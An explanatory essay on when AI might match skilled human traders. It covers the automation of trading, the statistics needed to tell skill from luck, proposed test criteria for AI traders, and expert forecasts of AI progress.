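# When AI will match skilled humans at financial trading and similar professional work

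## What traders do and which parts machines already handle

Financial trading is the buying and selling of shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and contracts whose value depends on them. Some traders act for clients, such as a pension fund that wants to change its holdings, and others trade their own firm's money. Computers took over much of this work long before language models existed. Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a review that the British government commissioned in 2011, repeated the usual estimates of the time that software made about half of the trades on the large European share exchanges and closer to three quarters on the American ones. These figures are rough, as the same document also gives a range of 30% to 70%. Jane Street's *Frontier Research for Quantitative Trading*, an undated recruiting page from a large trading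 firm, describes most of the firm's trading as fully automated, though some opportunities still call for quick human decisions. When AI will match a skilled trader therefore depends a good deal on which part of the work is being considered.

### Five kinds of work

A market maker continuously offers to buy and sell the same asset and earns the difference between the two prices. Suppose it bids $99.98 for a share and offers it at $100.02. If a seller and a buyer arrive one after the other, the market maker earns four cents and is left with no shares. The danger is adverse selection, where the other trader knows something the market maker does not. If buyers keep coming because they have worked out that the company is about to report good results, the market maker is selling at $100.02 a share that will soon trade at $105. Most of the skill lies in setting the two prices and moving them when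 the pattern of orders changes.

A trader executing a large order faces the same problem from the other side. In Young Cho, who helps lead machine-learning research at Jane Street, gave an example in *Finding Signal in the Noise* (2025), an episode of the firm's podcast, Signals and Threads. A state pension fund with no special knowledge needs to buy millions of dollars' worth of an index fund for its quarterly rebalancing. On an anonymous exchange, a market maker's program sells it share after share, and the people who run the program cannot tell how much more the buyer wants or why. They quote cautiously, so the pension fund gets a worse price. The trader handling the order can split it into small pieces over the day, or can call a market maker and say who is buying. A market maker who knows the order is routine can charge less.

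A discretionary trader decides trades by judgement. In Signals and Threads' *Wrestling the World into Rows* (2026), Eric Mannes, a former commodities trader at Jane Street, recalled the day oil fell below zero, which shows what that judgement may have to cover. On April 20, 2020, a crude-oil future (a contract for later delivery) that was about to expire settled at a negative price. Its holder was due to receive a thousand barrels per contract in Cushing, Oklahoma, where storage was filling up, and too few people were willing to take them. The negative price broke trading systems built on the assumption that prices are positive. A trader had to know about tank space in Oklahoma and decide whether that price was any guide to the value of an oil company's shares.

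Equity analysts estimate what companies are worth. For a chain of shops, an analyst reads the accounts and regulatory filings, questions the managers, forecasts sales and profits for the next few years and compares the resulting value with the share price. Some analysts also use alternative data, such as satellite photographs of car parks or spending records from a panel of credit cards, to estimate sales before the company reports them. The analyst produces a forecast or a recommendation, usually with a written argument, and somebody else may place the trade.

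Quantitative researchers look for patterns that predict prices and turn them into programs. Cho divided the work into four stages, again using the pension fund as the example. The researcher first explores what the fund owns and how often it trades, and might find that most of its orders barely move the market but that those in one odd holding do. The second stage is collecting the dates, sizes and prices of past trades, and correcting for share splits, changed names and companies that have since disappeared. A study that covers only companies that still exist will make almost any strategy look better than it was. The researcher then fits a model, perhaps a simple regression for a handful of data points or a neural network for millions. The last stage is rebuilding the result as a system that can trade reliably, and Cho considered the work only half done when that stage begins. Ron Minsky,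 who hosts the podcast and co-heads the firm's technology group, added that most research ideas are bad, so it helps to be able to discard them quickly.

### From nanoseconds to days

The fastest trading systems react to a new price in less than 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), in which time light travels about 30 metres. To react this fast, according to *Jane Street on GPUs, Trading, and Hiring*, a written summary of an interview with Minsky and a colleague, the firm puts its machines next to the exchange's own, measures the cable to the millimetre, and connects the network fibre directly to a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits an engineer can configure for a single task. The chip starts sending its reply before the whole incoming message has arrived. An FPGA typically runs at a few hundred million cycles a second, so it completes only a few dozen cycles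 in 100 nanoseconds, too few for a large model to finish its arithmetic.

When a decision can take microseconds or milliseconds, firms run more complex models on a combination of FPGAs, ordinary processors and graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. When it can wait for hours or until the end of the day, a few more seconds of calculation don't matter, so firms can use a very large model in a distant data centre, where space and power are easier to find. Firms also combine slow and fast programs. A slow model may estimate what an asset is worth, for instance, and a fast program then adjusts its quotes around that estimate. Cho said that researchers at the firm used to build the model first and consider the hardware later, but they increasingly start with the hardware's limits and look for the best model that fits within them.

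A person needs roughly a fifth of a second to react, and a large language model commonly needs seconds to write an answer, so neither can compete in the fastest trading. Machines took over that work because people react too slowly, which is weak evidence about how soon machines will match human judgement on a decision that takes an afternoon.

### Three things called "AI trading"

In the oldest form of automated trading, a person writes rules for a computer to follow, such as buying 1,000 shares every five minutes until the order is complete, or raising the quote on an oil fund whenever the oil future rises. A machine-learning model gets its rules from data. A researcher chooses what it should predict, such as the price one minute from now, and training on past market records sets the numbers inside it. The newest form is the large language model (LLM) agent, a program in which a language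 model reads information, uses tools and takes actions, such as placing orders, over many steps. An LLM agent might read a company's results, look up last year's figures, write out a reason to buy and send the order. The software that supplies the model's data, tools, prompts and limits is called its scaffold.

Programs that follow fixed rules do much of the fastest trading and much of the splitting of large orders into smaller ones. *Speed Traps* (Peng, Shachat and colleagues, 2020) observes that high-frequency traders get their speed partly from simple decision rules that need little computation. Machine-learning models forecast the prices on which market makers base their quotes, and they are the main product of much quantitative research. Minsky said on Signals and Threads that by March 2025 they drove a significant share of Jane Street's profit and loss. The firm's uses of language models,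 as Minsky described them then, were more modest. The models extracted data from text for other models to use, and the firm was building assistants to help its staff with programming and internal data. These uses support equity analysis and quantitative research, but a person or another model still makes the trade. Some LLM agents place their own orders, and public contests now let them trade current markets with real or simulated money. Such agents would matter most in discretionary trading, which depends on reading about the world and reasoning from it, because rules and price models do this poorly.

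Automation also reached some markets sooner than others. A company usually has one main class of identical shares, which trade on exchanges that publish prices all day, so a program has a steady stream of data and a standard way to send an order. The same company may have dozens of bonds with different maturities and interest rates, and many of them do not trade on a given day. A customer who wants one often asks a dealer for a price. The dealer knows who is asking but again faces adverse selection, and has very few past trades to help judge why the customer is asking. Foresight left such privately negotiated markets out of its study because people still dominated them in 2011. The interview summary still lists bonds as slower to automate than shares, and adds that a significant part of all trading takes place by chat and voice.

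### Why market data is hard to learn from

Jane Street takes in tens of terabytes of market data a day. Cho, repeating a colleague's comparison, said that finance has a hundred times as much data as the text used to train language models, but only one part in a hundred is useful and nobody knows which part. Millions of people set prices together, for reasons that no data set records, so even a good model explains only a very small part of price movements.

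It takes many trades to distinguish a small edge from luck. Suppose a model predicts the direction of a price correctly 51% of the time and wins or loses one dollar on each trade. After 100 independent trades, the expected gain is $2 and the typical swing from luck is $10. After 10,000 trades, the expected gain is $200 and the typical swing is $100, so the skill starts to become visible. A program that trades once a second makes 10,000 trades in under three hours, while a person who makes two trades a week would need nearly a century.

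Market conditions also change, whereas handwritten digits look much as they did decades ago. Cho remarked that a financial crisis seems to come along roughly every year, and afterwards the old relationships may no longer hold. With a simple model, a trader who understands why a pattern exists can sometimes correct the numbers by hand, as some did when the pandemic arrived. Nobody can do that with a large neural network. Researchers have to rely on testing it against data they held back from training, and even these tests can mislead them if several colleagues try similar ideas on the same data.

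Traders also compete with each other. Unlike a physical law, a pattern in prices disappears as traders find it and trade on it, which is why people at Jane Street call markets "anti-inductive". Mannes pointed out that when a firm starts to trade on a prediction, others also change their behaviour in response, and the training data doesn't show how they will do so.

The efficient-market hypothesis, in its common form, holds that prices already reflect all public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market by using that information, except by taking more risk. Few traders believe this is exactly true, but it explains why a profit is not, by itself, a sign of skill.

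### Return, risk and skill

Three measures help separate the two. For example, a fund might earn an average of 12% a year while the risk-free rate (the return on something like short-term government debt) is 4% and the share market returns 10%.

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of returns, which is how widely they vary around their average. A fund that returns an average of 12% a year when the risk-free rate is 4%, with annual volatility of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of (12 − 4) / 16, or 0.5. With half the volatility, its ratio would be 1.0. Sharpe ratios are annual unless stated otherwise.

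Factor exposure is the part of a return that comes from holding the whole market, or from a common style such as buying recent winners. Suppose the fund earns 12% a year while the market returns 10% and cash returns 4%, and the fund's holdings tend to move 1.2 times as much as the market. Anyone could have copied that exposure cheaply with borrowed money and an index fund, and earned 4 + 1.2 × (10 − 4), or 11.2%. Alpha is the return left after removing factor exposure, here 0.8 percentage points a year. It is the usual measure of skill, though its size depends on which factors the analyst removes.

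### The IBM experiment of 2001

*Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (Das, Hanson, Kephart and Tesauro, 2001) describes the first laboratory experiments in which people and programs traded with each other, run at IBM. Most large exchanges use a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers may post prices at any moment and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer. In the laboratory version, each buyer has a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum. If a buyer with a limit of $1.50 and a seller with a limit of $0.20 trade at $1.00, the buyer gains 50 cents and the seller 80. All traders know exactly what a unit is worth to them, so adverse selection does not arise, and there is no news to interpret.

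The software agents followed short rules that adapted to events. One type kept a profit margin and adjusted it in response to trades and refused quotes. The other used recent activity to estimate the chance that another trader would accept each possible price, then chose the price with the highest expected profit, which is that chance multiplied by the profit at that price. For example, a buyer with a limit of 100 that estimates a 50% chance at 90 and an 80% chance at 95 bids 90, because the expected profit is 5 at 90 and 4 at 95.

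IBM ran six experiments, each with equal numbers of people and agents. It slowed the agents down so that people could take part. The agents acted about once a second in five experiments and about once every five seconds in the other, though certain market events could trigger them sooner. The agents won all six. By Foresight's account, they made an average profit of 10,381 units, 41% more than the people's 7,358. Measured as a share of what each side would have earned if every trade had happened at the theoretical equilibrium price, the agents scored 102.6% and the people 87.6%, which makes the agents' score about 17% higher. This second comparison is probably fairer, because the two sets of figures suggest that the agents had more profit available to them. A score above 100% means that the agents took some of the profit that the people would have earned at the equilibrium price. The IBM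 team had not expected this, and wrote that such superiority might one day be worth "billions of dollars annually".

Later work suggested that the result applied more narrowly. De Luca and Cliff repeated the contest in *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction, Redux* (2011), and their agents earned about 22% more than people on average, with leads ranging from 5% to 36% across experiments. None of the people had traded electronically for a living. For the Foresight review, the same two researchers and their colleagues fed orders into the market gradually, whereas earlier experiments had released them all at once. The agents were no longer clearly better, and the review attributed their earlier advantage mainly to speed.

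Peng and colleagues went further and called the IBM result "knife-edged". In their markets with students at Wuhan University, fast agents beat people as buyers but lost to them as sellers. Overall, the fast agents took 49.96% of the available gains and the people took 48.97%. When the agents acted only every five seconds or so, the people took more, 51.05% against 47.34%.

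## Deciding what would count as matching a skilled trader

In IBM's laboratory markets, the experimenters knew what each unit was worth to each trader, so they could calculate the available profit and see who took more of it. Nobody can do that in a real market. Whether AI has matched a skilled trader therefore depends on which traders and market are chosen, how much money is traded, how long the record is and how much help the AI may have. Different reasonable choices give dates many years apart, and by the easiest of these standards AI has already matched skilled traders.

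### Which people

The lowest standard in common use is the median active manager, the middle performer among fund managers who choose their holdings instead of copying an index. Most of these managers do worse than the index. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), in *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, found that 67% of active funds investing in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 index in the first half of 2026, and that 79% trailed it in 2025. Fees are only part of the reason. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* found that 67% of the large-company accounts that managers ran for institutions trailed the index in 2025 even before fees. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026) reported that only 5% of active funds in large, fast-growing American companies survived and beat their passive benchmark over ten years. A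 program that buys and holds the whole index, as index funds do without any AI, will therefore usually beat the median manager of large American shares.

An experienced professional is harder to define. Choosing people by their past returns mostly selects those who were lucky. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024* found that American share funds in the top half of the rankings stayed there for five years less often than chance would suggest. Advisor Perspectives' *S&P Persistence Scorecard Reveals Universal Struggles for Active Strategies* (2026) reported that none of the funds investing in medium-sized companies that ranked in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there over the five-year period. A fund whose rank is random each year has only a 1-in-256 chance of four more top-quarter years in a row, so this result is weaker evidence against skill than it may seem. Still,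 if skill were strong and lasting, a few funds would probably have stayed in the top quarter.

A single working trader can also be a poor benchmark. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) tested its author's own trading rules on a gold fund, alongside strategies proposed by language models. The rules earned 34% from 2007 to 2016 but lost 13% from 2017 to 2025, while holding gold returned 257%. An AI that beat these rules in the second period would have shown very little. It is safer to compare the AI with a group of professionals defined by their job, such as people who have managed other people's money for ten years.

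The best trading firms set the highest standard, but they combine people with machines. Jane Street trades mostly by machine, so an AI competing with it would face people, price models and specialised hardware. Such firms also have little reason to publish each desk's results, and without those an outsider can't tell whether an AI has matched them.

### The terms of the comparison

An AI agent might suggest trades for a person to approve, or it might run a portfolio for a year without human intervention. Human traders also have risk limits and a manager who can stop them, so an AI that works within fixed limits is arguably doing the same job. The claim that it matches a skilled trader is weaker if someone vetoes its worst ideas or writes a trading strategy into its instructions, because that person is then partly responsible for the result. One workable rule is to set the limits before the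 test starts and publish a log of every later intervention.

Whether an AI matches a skilled trader can depend on the market chosen for the comparison. Ganti and colleagues found that in the first half of 2026, 77% of general government-bond funds trailed their benchmark, but only 38% of emerging-market share funds did. Before costs, an AI that only held the index would have beaten the median manager of the government-bond funds but lost to the median manager of the emerging-market funds.

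The amount of money matters because large orders move prices. A common approximation, which Gencay also uses, is that the price moves in proportion to the square root of the order's size. Suppose a strategy expects to gain 0.10% on each trade, and an order of $100,000 moves the price against it by 0.01%. An order of $10 million is 100 times as large, so it moves the price ten times as far, which cancels the whole gain. Success with a small account is therefore weak evidence that a strategy would work in a large fund, and success in a test that leaves out trading costs is even weaker evidence. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on trading with language models. Of the 75 that contained a trading test, 51% deducted no trading costs.

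Judging traders by return alone rewards risk-taking, and even the Sharpe ratio can improve simply because a trader holds the market while it rises. The information ratio instead divides the average return above a benchmark by the volatility of that difference. A fund that beats its index by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a volatility of 4 points, has an information ratio of 0.5. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, considers this ratio the best criterion for judging active investors.

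### How long the record must be

A measured Sharpe ratio is an estimate, and over a short period it may be mostly luck. The t-statistic compares the two. It is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard error, which is the typical size of the luck in that average. If yearly returns have volatility σ, the standard error over T years is σ/√T. A trader with an average excess return of m, and so an annual Sharpe ratio S = m/σ, can therefore expect

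t = m / (σ/√T) = S × √T.

Researchers often require a t-statistic of 2, which a trader without skill would reach by luck about 2% of the time. The necessary record is then T = 4/S² years, where S is the trader's annual Sharpe ratio. A trader with a ratio of 1 needs about 4 years, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16. In a six-week live contest, a trader would need a ratio near 6. The median test in Zhang's audit lasted 12 months, which requires a ratio of 2, and about a quarter lasted six months or less, which requires at least 2.8.

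These are minimum figures. A trader whose true Sharpe ratio is 1 has only an even chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2 after four years, because luck is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. An 80% chance requires a record of about eight years.

Comparing two traders usually takes longer, since both records contain luck. If their returns have the same volatility σ and a correlation r, the difference between them has a volatility of σ√(2(1 − r)), and

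t = (S₁ − S₂) × √(T / (2(1 − r))).

If two traders' Sharpe ratios differ by 0.5 and their returns are uncorrelated, it takes 32 years of data for the difference to reach a t-statistic of 2. With a correlation of 0.8, it takes 6.4 years, because much of the luck then affects both traders equally and cancels out.

| Sharpe ratio, or gap between two | One trader against cash | Two traders, r = 0 | Two traders, r = 0.8 |
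|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 years | 128 years | 26 years |
| 0.5 | 16 years | 32 years | 6.4 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 8 years | 1.6 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years | 5 months |

Giving the AI and the professional the same list of assets and the same benchmark therefore helps, as does comparing the AI with several professionals. If the correlation between every pair of competitors is 0.8, using the average of 20 people reduces the 6.4 years to about 3.4. Adding more people can't reduce it much further, because the AI's own luck remains.

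All of this concerns proving that one trader is better than another. Proving that they match requires a different test, because a contest that finds no significant difference may just have been too short. The organisers have to decide beforehand how much worse the AI may be and still count as a match, say 0.5 on the Sharpe ratio, and then test whether its shortfall is smaller than that. If the two are equally good, this takes as long as proving that one trader is better when the true gap is 0.5.

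The formulas assume that returns are independent from one period to the next, that their average and volatility stay constant, and that extreme results are rare. Real returns often break these assumptions. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, showed that multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 does not generally give the correct annual one, and the error can be large when one month's return helps to predict the next. Another problem is that some strategies, like insurers, earn a little in most months and occasionally lose a lot. If monthly returns have a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10 (a normal distribution has 0 and 3), a Sharpe ratio of 1 takes about seven years to prove instead of four, according to a more general formula that Gencay uses. This estimate is too low if the crash has not yet happened.

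A short test may also cover only one kind of market. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites TradingAgents, an LLM agent system whose developers reported Sharpe ratios of 5.60 to 8.21 for January to March 2024. Those ratios are statistically significant even over three months, with t-statistics of 2.8 to 4.1, but the shares involved (Apple, Alphabet and Amazon) were rallying at the time, and a program that simply follows rising prices could have produced similar figures.

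The arithmetic also applies only to a trader chosen in advance. If 20 unskilled agents trade independently in a contest, there is a 37% chance that at least one reaches a t-statistic of 2.

### Why fast trading is easier to judge

Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, gives a formula that Richard Grinold published in 1989:

information ratio = skill per bet × √(number of independent bets a year).

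Skill per bet is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. If every bet wins or loses the same amount, the model in the earlier example, which is right 51% of the time, has a skill of about 0.02, and someone who is right 55% of the time has about 0.1. Multiplying both sides by √T gives the t-statistic, which depends only on skill and the total number of bets. Reaching a t-statistic of 2 takes 4/skill² independent bets, however long they take to place.

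At a skill of 0.02, that takes 10,000 bets. A market maker's program that makes 1,000 independent trades a day reaches that number in ten trading days. A macro trader, who bets on things like interest rates and exchange rates, might find 20 independent opportunities a year. Even with five times the skill per bet, this trader needs 400 bets, which would take 20 years.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding how many bets are independent. If 50 positions all depend partly on falling interest rates, and the results of every two have a correlation of 0.2, they are worth fewer than five independent bets. Menchero notes that many practitioners mistakenly count each stock in a portfolio as a separate bet, which makes their expected information ratios too high. The market maker's 10,000 trades have the same problem if many of them came from a single large seller, so a few weeks is a better estimate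 than ten days. Results from those weeks would still be weak evidence of how the program would behave in a crisis.

Trading restrictions also affect results. A rule against short selling (selling a borrowed share in the hope of buying it back for less) stops a trader from acting on many negative forecasts. If the restrictions halve the information ratio, the track record needed to show skill becomes four times as long. The results of an AI and a person aren't directly comparable if they work under different restrictions.

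Proof will therefore probably come years earlier in market making than in slow discretionary trading, even if AI matches skilled traders at both at the same time. An evaluator can get evidence sooner by asking for many small forecasts, such as the next quarterly profit of each of several hundred companies, though this tests only part of a trader's job.

### Why the standard moves

A trader's results depend on who else is trading, whereas a chess program that beats a fixed opponent today will still beat it next year. *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) derives this from simple addition. Passive investors hold every security in proportion to its market value, so before costs they earn the market's return. The market's return is also the weighted average of what passive and active investors earn, so the average actively managed dollar must earn the market's return before costs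 and less after them. If one active investor beats the market, others must fall behind by the same number of dollars.

Lasse Pedersen replied in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (2018) that the equality holds only if the market never changes. Companies issue and buy back shares, and index providers replace members, so even passive investors must trade, and active managers as a group can profit from them. This leaves some room for professionals to be worth their fees, but not for everyone with a good AI to beat everyone else.

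A particular edge also fades as others learn of it. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) examined 97 patterns that researchers had used to predict share returns. Returns from trading on these patterns were 26% lower outside the periods originally studied, which they treat as an upper limit on how much of the original result was a statistical accident. After publication, returns were 58% lower. They estimate that trading by investors who had read the research caused the further decline of 32 percentage points.

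Something similar may have happened with language models. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) had ChatGPT models rate news headlines, then tested a strategy of buying shares with good news and selling short those with bad news. In a later version of the paper, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024, while use of such models spread. Because the periods are short, the standard error is about 2 for the first figure and 1.5 for the last, and luck alone could explain the drop from 2022 to 2023. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the evidence suggestive and warn that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could have used the strategy.

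Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model the half-life of a trading signal as ln 2 divided by the sum of the signal's natural decay rate and the extra decay rate from AI systems that trade on similar predictions. They estimate a half-life of 18 months at what they take to be current levels of AI use, compared with five to seven years before AI. These figures come from a calibrated model and simulations, so they are a guess about real markets. If they are roughly right, many edges will disappear before anyone can prove they exist, and only traders who keep finding new signals can build a long record. For example, a trader might have a single signal whose Sharpe ratio starts at 1 and halves every 18 months while volatility stays the same. The expected t-statistic of the whole record would peak at 0.94 after about 2.7 years and then decline. It would reach 2 only if the Sharpe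 ratio started above 2.1.

In *The Limits of AI Trading*, Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) present a theoretical model of a market where people and AI trade together. They presented it that July at a meeting of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American network of economists. Each person receives a private, imperfect signal of what an asset is worth. The AI traders receive no signal and learn by trial and error how much to buy or sell at each price. The price reflects some of the people's information, but also the trades of others who buy and sell for unrelated reasons.

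The AI traders all arrive at the same strategy, the best one for a trader who sees only the price. Each one's profit falls towards zero as their number grows. The most sophisticated people always earn more than the AI, because they combine their own private signal with what they learn from the price, and trade less aggressively to reveal less of what they know. The AI can beat the least sophisticated people, who ignore the information in prices, but only when there is little unrelated trading and the private signals are neither very precise nor very imprecise.

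Dou and colleagues partly assume the human advantage in their model, because they deliberately give the AI no information of its own. An LLM agent that reads company filings and news would have some, so the model can't show that people will always stay ahead of such agents. The result about crowding seems more likely to apply to them, since it depends on many traders using the same strategy.

An AI might match a skilled trader of 2026 and still earn no alpha a few years later, because its rivals had bought the same model. Falling profits would then reflect how widely the AI had spread rather than any decline in its skill. A fair criterion compares people and AI over the same months and specifies whether the people may use AI.

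### Three criteria

Sharpe advised comparing a manager with a practical alternative named in advance, and Zhang recommended that every study of AI trading report its dates, model, costs and the number of strategies tried. The criteria below follow this advice. Each requires the organisers to publish the model, scaffold, limits and starting date before the first trade, and to enter only one agent.

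The easiest uses the median fund manager:

> An LLM agent manages at least $1 million in shares of large American companies for one calendar year. It passes if its return after all costs is higher than the median active fund's return for funds of the same type. The comparison uses a fund database named in advance and includes every fund that existed on January 1, with funds that close during the year ranked last.

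An index fund would have passed this test in 2025, and an unskilled agent could pass it by luck. Passing mainly shows that an agent can run a portfolio for a year without a serious mistake.

A harder criterion uses experienced professionals:

For five years, an LLM agent and 20 people with at least ten years' experience each of managing money run separate portfolios of $10 million. All choose from the same 500 shares, with the same data and risk limits. The people may not use LLM agents, and nobody may change the agent's trades. The judges use monthly returns and a published formula to calculate the Sharpe ratios after costs and the standard error of the difference between the agent's ratio and the people's average. The agent passes if its ratio plus 0.5 exceeds the people's average by at least two standard errors, and it also returns more than an index fund named at the start.

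If the returns have a correlation of 0.8, an agent exactly as good as the average professional would pass the statistical part of the test about two times in three. The test includes an index fund because the professionals may have no skill worth matching.

The hardest uses the best firms:

In this test, an AI system manages at least $5 billion across shares, bonds, currencies and commodities for five years, without anyone choosing, changing or vetoing a trade. An outside auditor receives monthly returns after costs for the system and for five leading hedge funds named before the first trade. The system passes if its Sharpe ratio is at least as high as the highest among the five funds, and if its alpha, calculated by a method published at the start, has a t-statistic of at least 4.

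The best of five results will usually include some good luck, so the system has to match a rival that was both skilled and lucky. The rivals may use any AI they like, so the standard rises as the technology improves. A t-statistic of 4 over five years requires annual alpha of about 1.8 times the annual volatility that remains after removing factor exposure. A system that began on January 1, 2027 could not pass before the end of 2031, even if it was good enough on its first day.

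## When AI researchers and finance professionals expect it

The best-known survey of AI researchers used a much broader criterion than any of these three. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. The survey took place in the autumn of 2023, so the answers are now three years old and mainly of historical interest, but people still quote them, and they show how much a date can depend on the wording of a question.

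### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

The research group AI Impacts ran the survey. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that nothing seriously disrupted science and estimate when such machines would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted them. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060.

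The 2047 date is the year in which the respondents' average probability reached 50%, not the answer of a typical respondent. Each person supplied three points, such as the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's points, then averaged the curves. If one person was certain of success by 2030 and another was certain it would not come before 2100, their average would stay at 50% from 2030 to 2100.

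When 774 respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. That is 69 years later than the forecast for tasks, which makes little sense because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap but suggest several possible reasons. Before the occupations question, respondents answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may have included physical work when thinking of occupations but not when thinking of tasks. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisturbed.

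When a journal published the survey, PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reported it as new and took the gap to mean that society would be slow to adopt the technology. But respondents were told to ignore adoption in both questions, so this explanation works only if many of them misread the question.

A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents received a set of probabilities and gave a year for each, and the other half received a set of years and gave a probability for each. The first group's 50% date for machines that can do every task was 17 years away, and the second group's was 34. Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally because they had no evidence that either was more accurate.

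The four occupations did not include trading, and finance was not among the five job groups that respondents most often named as the last to be automated. The most common answer was computing and mathematics, with 91 responses, so many of these researchers expected work like their own to last longest. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, which is normal for a survey of this size but could bias the results if people with strong views were more likely to answer.

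### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts in tournaments. Panel members forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. In the survey, AGI means a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

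The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%, which is half of 80%. If the chance then rises steadily until 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. This conversion is rough because the medians may come from different people.

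The definition covers traders, since their work is mainly non-physical. The survey date could therefore serve as a late limit for trading, with AI matching traders before it matches everyone else. However, a system could do 90% of a trader's tasks and still fail at the few that earn most of the money. The definition also compares AI with the professionals of 2025, but a system in a real market would compete with whoever is trading at the time and whatever AI they use.

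Participants in a 2025 forecasting survey gave a much earlier date. Their median forecast for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Leaving out physical work may explain some of the difference from Grace and colleagues' 2047. But the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 forecast also leaves it out, so most of the gap between 2030 and 2050 probably reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

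The accuracy of short-term forecasts hasn't settled that disagreement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the survey's predictions for 2025 with what happened. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

The expert panel underestimated AI progress on at least one measure of programming ability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% on one version of the test. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

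The 2026 survey also seems to have underestimated AI progress. Its experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of the year AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. The panel's longer-term forecasts may also be too late, although progress in programming may not carry over to markets.

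None of these headline forecasts is about trading. Most of the people who have spoken about it directly run trading firms, and they rarely give a date.

### Why Ron Minsky calls trading "AGI-complete"

Ron Minsky, Jane Street's co-head of technology, described trading as "AGI-complete" in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, according to Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*. Jane Street's *A look inside our newest data center* introduces the interview. Minsky was adapting a term from computer science, where a problem is "complete" for a class of problems if a method for solving it would also solve every other problem in the class.

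Minsky argues that traders have to predict the future to work out what things are worth, and that almost anything can affect the future value of some asset. The price of an oil contract once depended on tank space in Oklahoma, and the price of a drug company's shares may depend on a detail of cell biology. Any subject that an AI doesn't understand can therefore cause it to misprice something. If Minsky is right, nobody will fully automate trading before AI can do every other kind of intellectual work.

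This is a strong argument about pricing assets perfectly, but no human trader prices them perfectly. An AI that only has to match people can make as many mistakes as they do and, like them, ignore most facts about the world. Jane Street itself earns money from models that use only a stream of prices and orders. Even if trading is AGI-complete in Minsky's sense, AI could match most traders long before AGI.

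Minsky also argues that models do well in normal conditions but people are better at handling sudden changes in how the market behaves, according to the summary of the interview, *Jane Street on GPUs, Trading, and Hiring*. The summary adds that very volatile days are the most profitable for market makers, so people still need to supervise and adjust the models.

A made-up example shows why a few days could matter so much. Suppose a firm earns $1 million on each of 240 ordinary days in a year and $20 million on each of ten extreme ones. A system that handles only the ordinary days covers 96% of the days but earns 55% of the profit. An evaluator who tested it for three months without an extreme day would see no difference between the system and the firm.

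Automating one part of the work also shifts competition to the remaining parts. According to Blockworks, early algorithmic traders such as Renaissance Technologies won by finding patterns that others missed. By the mid-2000s many firms could find the same patterns, so they competed on speed, and in the 2010s they looked for an advantage in unusual data such as satellite pictures of car parks. Blockworks thinks competition has now returned to ideas. A human skill that still sets one firm apart from another can therefore become more valuable until machines learn it too.

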